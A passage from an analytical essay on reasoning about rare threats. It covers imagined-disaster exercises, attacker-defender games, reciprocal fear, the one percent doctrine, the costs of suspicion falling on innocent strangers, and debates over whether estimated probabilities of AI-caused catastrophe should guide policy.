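These rules are easier to apply to threats that somebody has thought of. To find other threats, organisations often ask people to imagine disasters, but imagining a disaster makes it seem more likely. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use imagination to find threats without letting it set the probabilities. They wrote about advanced AI, where they think the main difficulty is that many possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined.

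Their model is an exercise that American insurers already carry out under a government programme for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and the wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres. Nothing like this has ever happened in any city. The insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

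Carpenter and colleagues would add estimates of probability and make the exercise continuous:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates.
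5. It publishes the story and the revised estimate of the total risk.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again from the second step.

The total is the expected loss from disasters that have happened plus the expected loss from those people have only imagined. Suppose that past kinds of disaster cost $50 million a year on average, and that the underwriters judge an imagined attack would happen once in 200 years and do $20 billion of damage, which adds $100 million a year. Someone who counts only past disasters would put the total at $50 million instead of $150 million.

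Carpenter and colleagues describe the missing $100 million as a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. They also assume that errors in the underwriters' estimates of damage cancel out on average. If the underwriters consistently exaggerate, each new story could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues accept this, and show that when writers and underwriters are both too anxious, someone who took no part in the exercise may judge the risk better.

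This is why *Dark Speculation* proposes keeping the two jobs apart. The writers are free to be alarming, while the underwriters can read a terrifying story and still decide that the event will almost never happen. The psychological evidence suggests that this separation will help only partly, since the underwriters also read the stories, and vivid descriptions may affect them as they seemed to affect the law students. Experience in pricing risks may protect the underwriters, but *Dark Speculation* assumes this without testing it.

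The chance that a bomb will explode on that particular corner at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriters have to estimate the chance of some attack of roughly that kind. The story's details help them work out the damage but may distract them from how many other attacks are of the same kind. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail a story needs.

The details are more clearly useful for finding precautions. In another story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. Someone could intervene at each step. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that if anyone asks an AI system for this kind of help, security agencies should check laboratories for the materials and consider warning passengers. The agencies can choose this warning sign in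 advance without agreeing on the probability of an attack.

Carpenter and colleagues also consider when the agency should stop. It should pay for another round only if the story and the pricing together cost less than the expected benefit, including better estimates and any new precautions. The walker applied the same test to looking back, but it is much harder to use here because the benefit of the next round depends on a catastrophe that nobody has imagined yet. They expect the early rounds to be the most useful, at least where other people would gradually notice the same dangers anyway. They have not shown that the procedure improves real decisions, and they suggest that the best way to find out is to try it.

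## Attackers who respond, and strangers wrongly suspected

The walker has so far treated the chance of attack as a fact about the street that their own choices can't change. A town can't change the chance of a storm by building a higher sea wall, though it will suffer less damage. But a burglar who finds a new lock on one door may try the house next door, go home, or come back with better tools, so the probability of a burglary depends partly on the precaution. Precautions against people can also affect someone who meant no harm.

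### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts often use this formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" means only the probability that someone attempts an attack. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. In the nineteenth century, forecasters used a version of the formula for floods on the Thames, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which the US Congress requested.

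Suppose a river rises dangerously once in 100 years, its levee then fails one time in ten, and a flood does $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If engineers strengthen the levee so that it fails one time in 50, the expected loss falls to $100,000 a year. Unlike an attacker, a river doesn't look for the weakest levee, but the three factors are still not quite independent, because better protection can encourage people to build on the flood plain.

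The National Research Council concluded that multiplying the three factors was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Suppose the guards at a depot leave its gate open on half of all days. Analysts multiply a 10% yearly chance of an attempt by a vulnerability of 50% and get a 5% chance of a successful attack. But an attacker who watches the gate will strike only when it is open, so the true chance is 10%. A second depot, with the same chance of an attempt and a vulnerability of 70% every day, has a 7% chance. The formula therefore wrongly ranks the second depot as more dangerous.

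Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its three inputs, and that those inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He also argues that analysts cannot simply add up the risks it gives for separate targets, and that its scores do not show how best to divide a budget.

Analysts could correct the depot's figures by estimating how often the gate is open when someone attacks. They would find it harder to allow for attackers who change their plans in response to the defence. As the National Research Council points out, analysts who ignore these changes will overstate a precaution's value if attackers switch to other targets, and understate it if the precaution deters them altogether. The break-even figures for air marshals left out both effects.

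Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker responds to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, he chooses the third. The two attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening. If he instead chooses whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, any ranking will come true, even a random one.

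Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. An attacker with no further information would choose B, so defending heavily against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B will work, and will switch to A if it won't. Defending against both plans then saves more:

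0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives

Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Brown and Cox's examples disprove the claim that the formula is reliable in general, but they are invented, so they can't show how often it leads to bad decisions.

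### Guarding two targets

Cox recommends that defenders work out an attacker's best response to each possible precaution, then choose the precaution that leaves the defenders best off. A small game shows how this can work without an estimate of where the attacker will strike.

Suppose a defender has two buildings, worth 100 and 60, and one guard. An attack destroys a building unless the guard is there. If the guard always stands at the first building, the attacker will destroy the second and the defender will lose 60. If the guard always stands at the second, the defender will lose 100.

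The defender does better by choosing at random each night. Let g be the probability of guarding the first building. Then

expected loss if he attacks the first = 100 × (1 − g)

expected loss if he attacks the second = 60 × g

The two are equal when g = 100/160, or 62.5%, and both are then 37.5. If the defender guards the first building more often than this, the attacker can do better at the second, and if less often, at the first. Guarding it 62.5% of the time therefore gives the defender the smallest worst-case loss, which is the maximin rule applied to a real opponent.

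If the defender instead relies on past attacks, and half of them were at each building, the formula gives a risk of 50 for the first building and 30 for the second. The defender therefore guards the first building every night. The attacker notices and attacks the second, and the loss is 60.

The game still assumes that the defender knows what the buildings are worth, that the guard never fails, and that there is no third target. If the guard stopped only 80% of attacks, the defender would have to guard the first building 68.75% of the time, and the expected loss would be 45. The game also assumes that the attacker cannot see where the guard is on a given night. If he could, the random policy would lose an average of 75, and the defender should always guard the first building instead.

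The expected loss is 37.5 wherever the attacker strikes, so the defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, though knowing would help. Suppose the attacker values the first building at 60 and the second at 100. The defender could then guard the first slightly more than 37.5% of the time. The attacker would still prefer the second building, where he would usually meet the guard, and the defender's expected loss would be only about 22.5.

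The game also does not give the probability that anyone will attack. It shows where to put a guard the defender has already hired, but not whether the guard is worth his wages. Real problems have far more than two targets. The National Research Council recommended exploring models of this kind but warned that nobody had yet developed full versions for problems of realistic complexity.

### Precautions that create the danger

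In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise at night and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder may fear this and shoot before the burglar does. Each may have brought a gun only for protection, but each gun gives the other a reason to fire.

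Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, wanted to know whether this fear could make two rational people shoot. In his game, each gets 1 if nobody shoots, h for shooting when the other doesn't, −h for being shot without shooting, and 0 if both shoot. Let P be the chance that the other person will shoot without good reason, perhaps by mistake. Then

value of holding fire = (1 − P) × 1 − P × h

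value of shooting = (1 − P) × h

Holding fire is better as long as P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, the householder should hold fire unless the burglar is more than 50% likely to shoot without good reason.

Schelling found that in this game, each person's worry about the other's worry does not gradually make violence more likely. If both people's chances of shooting without reason are below the limit, and both people know it, neither has any further cause for fear, and the result is peace. If either chance is above the limit, both people shoot.

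Fear does build up if it makes people more likely to fire by accident. Suppose, to simplify Schelling's version, that each person has a 5% chance of firing by mistake, plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then rise to 10%. If each adds four-fifths of the other's chance instead of half, both rise to 25%, and if each adds all of it, they keep rising until somebody is certain to shoot.

The same can happen between countries that rely on radar. A government that fears a surprise attack may demand less evidence before it retaliates. It will then miss fewer real attacks, but it is more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and start a war. Its rival now has more to fear and may lower its own standard of evidence. Nesse's smoke detector can be oversensitive without this danger, because its false alarms don't start fires.

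Schelling concluded that people can gain by making their opponents feel safer. He compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a householder who stays upstairs, turns on the lights and shouts that the police are coming protects himself without giving the burglar much reason to shoot.

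Some American evidence suggests the problem is real. From 2005, Florida and more than 20 other states widened the right to use lethal force in self-defence, often by removing the duty to retreat first. *Reciprocal Fear and Castle Doctrine* (Sethi, 2012) discusses a study by the economists Cheng and Hoekstra, who compared changes in crime in these states with changes elsewhere. They found no sign that the laws deterred burglary, robbery or aggravated assault. Murder and manslaughter rose by 7 to 9%, or about 500 to 700 extra deaths a year.

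Sethi suspects that many of these killings happened in disputes that escalated, where one person struck first out of fear. The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, because homicide counts don't record what the killers feared. Cheng and Hoekstra offer the simpler explanation that more people killed because the laws reduced the legal risk of doing so.

### The one percent doctrine

Defence and pre-emption are both responses to a possible attack. A lock or a taxi protects the person who uses it and does nothing to a neighbour who never planned any harm. Pre-emption means striking a suspected attacker first, so a false alarm injures somebody innocent. (International lawyers usually keep the word for strikes against an imminent attack, and call a strike against a more distant danger "preventive".)

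The journalist Ron Suskind attributed the best-known argument for acting early to Dick Cheney, then the American vice president. Two months after September 11, 2001, officials told Cheney that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. In a passage Suskind read out in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

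Cheney was right that a 1% chance of such a disaster is far too high to ignore. Suppose a nuclear attack on a city would do $1 trillion of harm. A 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would justify a great deal of police work and diplomacy. Treating the attack as certain would justify spending up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. It would also make further evidence irrelevant unless that evidence brought the chance below 1%. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* criticises Cheney's doctrine for separating analysis from action in this way. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* argues that such thinking takes time and money away from working out how likely various dangers are.

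According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind wrote that Cheney applied the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein's Iraq. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and searched for weapons until shortly before the American-led invasion in March 2003. No inspection of a large country could have convincingly shown that the chance of a hidden weapons programme was below 1%, so anyone strictly following the doctrine had no reason to wait for the inspectors. After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

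The doctrine's role in causing the war is less clear. Sullivan (2006), in *The One Percent Doctrine, RIP?*, thought it helped explain why the administration ignored the caveats in its intelligence about Iraq, but pointed out that it did not fit the administration's much milder response to North Korea. Officials who treated every such danger as a certainty would have had to act against both countries, so other considerations must have mattered too.

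The doctrine sets far too low a threshold for going to war. If a war does a tenth as much harm as the attack it is meant to prevent, the chance of that attack has to be above 10% to justify the war, even if the war removes the danger completely. The doctrine is also dangerous when both sides follow it. Two hostile governments can seldom be 99% sure that the other won't attack, so each would have to act as if the other were about to strike. In Schelling's game, shooting because there is a 1% chance that the other side will shoot makes sense only if a successful surprise attack is at least 99% as good as peace.

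### Who pays for false alarms

The walker's false alarms have cost only taxi fares. In the look-back example, about one in 1,100 of the strangers who looked suspicious was an attacker. The others lose nothing when the walker takes a taxi, and they may never know they were suspected. But if the walker uses pepper spray on every suspicious stranger, about 1,099 innocent people get hurt for each attacker stopped.

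The break-even formula can take account of them. Let H be the harm that a precaution does to a stranger who turns out to be harmless. If that harm counts as much as the walker's own, the precaution is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × H

The table uses the usual loss of $200,000 from an attack. The other figures are invented, except for what taking a taxi and crossing the road cost the walker, and the share of danger each removes.

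| Precaution | Cost to the walker | Cost to a harmless stranger | Share of danger removed | Break-even chance, counting only the walker | Break-even chance, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a taxi | $20 | $0 | All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Crossing the road | 5 cents | $1 | A quarter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| Reporting him to the police | $1 | $500 | Four-fifths | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 320 |
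| Using pepper spray | $1 | $2,000 | All | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 101 |

If only the walker matters, spraying a stranger is easier to justify than taking a taxi, because the spray is cheaper. Counting the stranger's pain as well makes the taxi easier to justify. At a chance of one in 1,100, the walker may take a taxi or cross the road, but should not report or spray the stranger merely because he looks suspicious. Many people would demand still stronger evidence before hurting him, because they think injuring an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent an equal injury.

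Crossing the road to avoid a stranger can also burden the stranger, who may notice. In *Just Walk on By* (1986), the Black journalist Brent Staples described how, when he was a graduate student out for a walk in Chicago, a white woman ahead of him looked back anxiously, walked faster and then ran. Similar incidents continued over the years, and he began whistling Vivaldi at night so that people would relax. One such incident may do little harm, but the harm adds up when the same person experiences many.

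The total number of false alarms does not show how they are distributed. Suppose 1,000 harmless men each walk behind somebody on 200 nights a year, and the people in front find 5% of them suspicious on any night. That makes 10,000 false alarms a year. If suspicion falls at random, each man is suspected about ten times. If it always falls on the same 50 men, each of them is suspected 200 times and the others never are.

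### Suspicion based on group statistics

Phaedra Starling's essay *Schrödinger's Rapist* (2009) gives the cautious person's side. When a strange man approaches a woman, she cannot tell whether he is dangerous until it may be too late. Starling argues that the woman is therefore entitled to decide for herself how much risk to accept. Starling asks men to understand this and to leave a woman alone if she shows she doesn't want to talk.

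Starling estimated that about one man in 60 is a rapist. The chance of attack in any one meeting must be far lower, because even a rapist does not attack most of the women he meets. Her argument still holds at that lower chance. The woman loses almost nothing by ending a conversation and the man loses very little, so even a small chance of attack is enough to justify ending it.

Critics objected that people could use the same reasoning to avoid members of a racial group with a high rate of recorded crime. Defenders can reply that Starling was writing about men who choose to approach a woman and can easily stop. This reply defends her advice but not every use of her argument, since a man walking home along the same street as a woman has not approached her.

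In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2011) argued that people in a society divided by race face a dilemma. They can ignore statistics about racial groups and lose relevant information, or absorb them and also acquire associations that distort their judgment of individuals or take effort to control. She opens with the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at a Washington club in 1995 when a white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Gendler also described how stereotypes harm the people they are about, citing evidence that people do worse on a test when reminded of a stereotype about them.

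Joshua Mugg (2013) replied that this last finding shows harm from outside pressure rather than from holding biased beliefs. Georgi Gardiner (2018) argued that people who form such beliefs have usually misjudged the evidence, so accuracy and fairness conflict less than they seem to. Franklin's case supports her. He pointed out that all the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he wasn't wearing one.

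Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that some inferences from racial statistics are unreasonable even when the statistics are accurate. In *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations*, she says that people should not treat a claim as settled unless their evidence is good enough given the harm a mistake would do. When many people rely on the same generalisation, their mistakes repeatedly harm the same group. Her argument is about treating the claim as true, so it allows someone to think an attack slightly possible and take a taxi. But it is a reason not to treat a stranger as an attacker when the chance that they are one is one in 1,100.

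In *Demographic Statistics in Defensive Decisions*, Bolinger considers people who injure someone in mistaken self-defence and cite crime rates as an excuse. She replies that everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, that the chance of attack is tiny in nearly all of them, and that belonging to a group is the wrong kind of fact to weaken a person's right not to be harmed. The last claim is the most controversial. Someone who judges actions only by their expected results would consider any accurate information relevant, though they would also have to count the harm to everyone wrongly suspected.

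A simple calculation supports her point about tiny chances. Suppose members of some group attack at four times the average rate. If the average chance is one in 80,000, theirs is one in 20,000, which is still too low to justify the $20 taxi. The stranger's behavior is much better evidence. By the walker's estimate, attackers are 40 times as likely as harmless strangers to cross the road both times the walker does, which would raise the chance from one in 80,000 to about one in 2,000. A harmless stranger can avoid giving this sign, but he can't change which group others think he belongs to.

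A stranger walking behind someone at night can also make himself less alarming. Whistling Vivaldi may reassure the walker, but an attacker could do that too. If the stranger drops back or turns down another street, he gives up his chance to attack, which is real evidence that he means no harm. This takes a harmless man a minute or so. It is reasonable to ask it of anyone who finds himself close behind a lone walker at night, but much less fair if only some men have to do it every time they go out.

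## Whether estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe should guide policy

The walker can look up how often strangers attack people, but nobody has comparable records for a catastrophe caused by AI, such as AI systems killing most of humanity or permanently taking control from people. Researchers and forecasters still give probabilities for such a catastrophe, and some people want governments to restrict AI because of them. Others think nobody can estimate the probability, which leaves open what governments should do instead.

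### The case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radically new technology. When printing began, nobody knew that it would make the scientific revolution possible or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He would still choose to have the printing press.

He thought people who argue at length about AI destroying humanity talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". Describing how everything could end is easier than describing how a complicated society will hold together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they talk. He recommended "radical agnosticism" instead, and regarded every specific future, including extinction, as unlikely.

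He expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody can stay safely on the ground. Americans had lived for decades with their country dominant and without radical technological change, and he thought this period was ending anyway. He also argued that AI might help with other threats to humanity, and that China might build it first if Americans waited. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. But he supported work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and had funded some of it.

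This is a better argument than "nobody knows, so don't worry" because Cowen compares two uncertain courses, like the walker choosing between a stranger on the street and a stranger driving the taxi. But he still needs a reason to think that going ahead is safer, and the reasons he gives are forecasts. He expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he expects countries not to cooperate. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI, it is hard to see how he can be confident that the good will outweigh the bad.

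A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* pointed out that uncertainty about the distant effects of AI doesn't answer a technical argument that a particular system will be dangerous soon. Engineers can sometimes predict that a reactor design will melt down, even though nobody can predict what nuclear power will eventually do to society.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He couldn't tell how Cowen inferred safety from uncertainty, so he considered three possible arguments and tested them by imagining that astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

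Very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, but that is a weak reason to assume AI won't unless somebody gives a strong argument that it will. No alien starship has ever approached the Earth either, and that would hardly be a reason to ignore one that did. People can also choose the base rate that suits them. None of the roughly 100 major inventions since agriculture wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%.

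Laplace's rule of succession doesn't help to settle whether AI belongs with the inventions or with the early human species. It gives a probability of about 1% based on the inventions (1 ÷ 102) and 93% based on the species (13 ÷ 14). Neither class matches AI well, since most inventions can't act by themselves and no early human species was designed by the one before it. More data about inventions or fossils would not show which class AI belongs to.

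Counting possible futures can't tell us how likely the aliens are to kill everyone, because the answer depends on how people divide up the list. Suppose extinction is one of 100 possibilities, and in the others the aliens do things like study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. Giving extinction a 1% chance again relies on the principle of indifference. Adding another 100 harmless stories would halve that estimate, and adding 100 ways for the aliens to kill everyone would raise it.

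Alexander compares the objection that nobody has proved the danger to a claim some doctors made in early 2020, that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either. A lack of evidence is reassuring only when people have other reasons to expect a negative answer. For example, a drug that nobody has tested probably doesn't cure cancer, because most drugs don't.

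All three objections are sound, but none addresses the claim that stopping is dangerous too. Alexander's own position is also weaker than his criticism. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, but his reply doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%.

People who reason in this way can badly overestimate a danger. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's answer is 700 times too high. Alexander is right that ignorance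 doesn't make a danger small, but it isn't evidence that the danger is large.

### Looking for a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a different conclusion from the same ignorance. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they objected to governments using such forecasts, but not to academics or companies making them. They argued that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so it has to be able to explain where its numbers came from. They considered three possible explanations.

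A forecaster could estimate a probability from past cases. This works very well for coin tosses and well enough for car insurance, where choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. It is harder for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, and a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. It is harder still for human extinction caused by AI. People have compared this with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

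Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids, but forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust an impact would throw up and whether harvests would fail. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

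Even plentiful data may not be enough to estimate the probability of an event this extreme. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a clear mathematical pattern. titotal extended the trend line to an attack that kills everyone and got a three in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. If the line curves down very slightly, the chance is at least 1,000 times lower. The deadliest attacks on record killed too few people to help much in estimating the chance of extinction.

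The only basis left for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and think the only reason to trust one would be the forecaster's record on other questions.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Their main evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts spent months debating with superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, and each group tried to change the other's minds. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph.

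Most of the newer expert estimates are higher, though the questions differ. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The most recent expert figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

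| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 10% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
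| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

In the panel's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Combining the two estimates requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported a 23% probability of rapid progress but later corrected the wording, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would describe the world of 2030 as closest to the rapid scenario. An expert could predict this and still be sure that most of the panel would disagree.

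The survey of researchers has other problems. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies to critics that misunderstandings have made its methods look less reliable than they are. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that worried and unworried people within each group were equally likely to respond.

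Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. titotal describes an even larger gap among American college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. After they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to complete the phrase "1 in X", their median was one in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. Experts' answers may vary less than this, but people clearly don't just report a number they already had in mind.

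Some prominent researchers admit that their estimates have little basis. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and then calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate".

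### Testing the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing two forecasters' past forecasts won't settle a disagreement between them about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true figure. The second does the same, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that. She could therefore overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000.

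There are two common ways to score forecasts. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, the second forecaster loses about 0.01 on the log score and 0.0001 on the Brier score, while the first loses almost nothing.

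The two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, so their average scores are extremely close. Ignoring constants,

gap in log score = about 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

gap in Brier score = about 0.01 × 0.01² = 1 in 1,000,000

Luck also affects the averages. Over N forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor put its typical effect at √(0.1 ÷ N). To make this much smaller than the gap, N has to be roughly

1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million forecasts for the log score

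1 ÷ 0.01⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts for the Brier score

They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers. But their calculation assumes that the two forecasters judge different events, so one may be luckier than the other. If both judge the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a chance below 1%. Someone who asked only about very rare events would need fewer forecasts still. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and her forecasts are right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

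The exaggeration can therefore be detected with a few hundred suitable events. The main difficulty is again the lack of a reference class. No AI extinctions have occurred, and someone who is good at judging the chance of floods or coups may be bad at judging the chance of AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more drawn to forecasting. The log score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the higher end of their range, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is unlimited. This last point undermines the estimates less than it seems to, because the scoring rule encourages such forecasters to report the average of the probabilities they consider possible, as Narayanan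 and Kapoor say in a footnote. That average is the figure needed to calculate expected loss.

Mistakes can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each (0.5^6 is 1.6%). Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Anyone who breaks an AI catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities can make the same mistake.

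### What rough numbers are good for

Defenders of these forecasts reply that policymakers will hear claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. One reader may take this to mean 1% and another 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor's word "negligible" is just as vague.

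People can misread probability estimates. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about 1,000 times too high for an optimist. They concluded that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that officials then interpret those numbers as vague fears again.

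Numbers also allow people to check their opinions against each other. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but says that it would rise to one in 1,000 if AI helped hackers to shut down the American power grid. If the sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of such an attack, the chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe is already

0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

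This is ten times the sceptic's figure for all catastrophes, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. Someone who had called the danger "negligible" instead of giving a number might never have noticed the inconsistency.

Forecasts can also show how opinions change as news arrives. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate had risen to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. An official who found 34% too uncertain to act on could still have learned something from the rise. Admittedly, those forecasters could observe troop movements, and within weeks everyone could see whether they were right.

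Some questions about AI are equally easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions, made in spring 2026, of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts if people choose the milestones carefully. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams.

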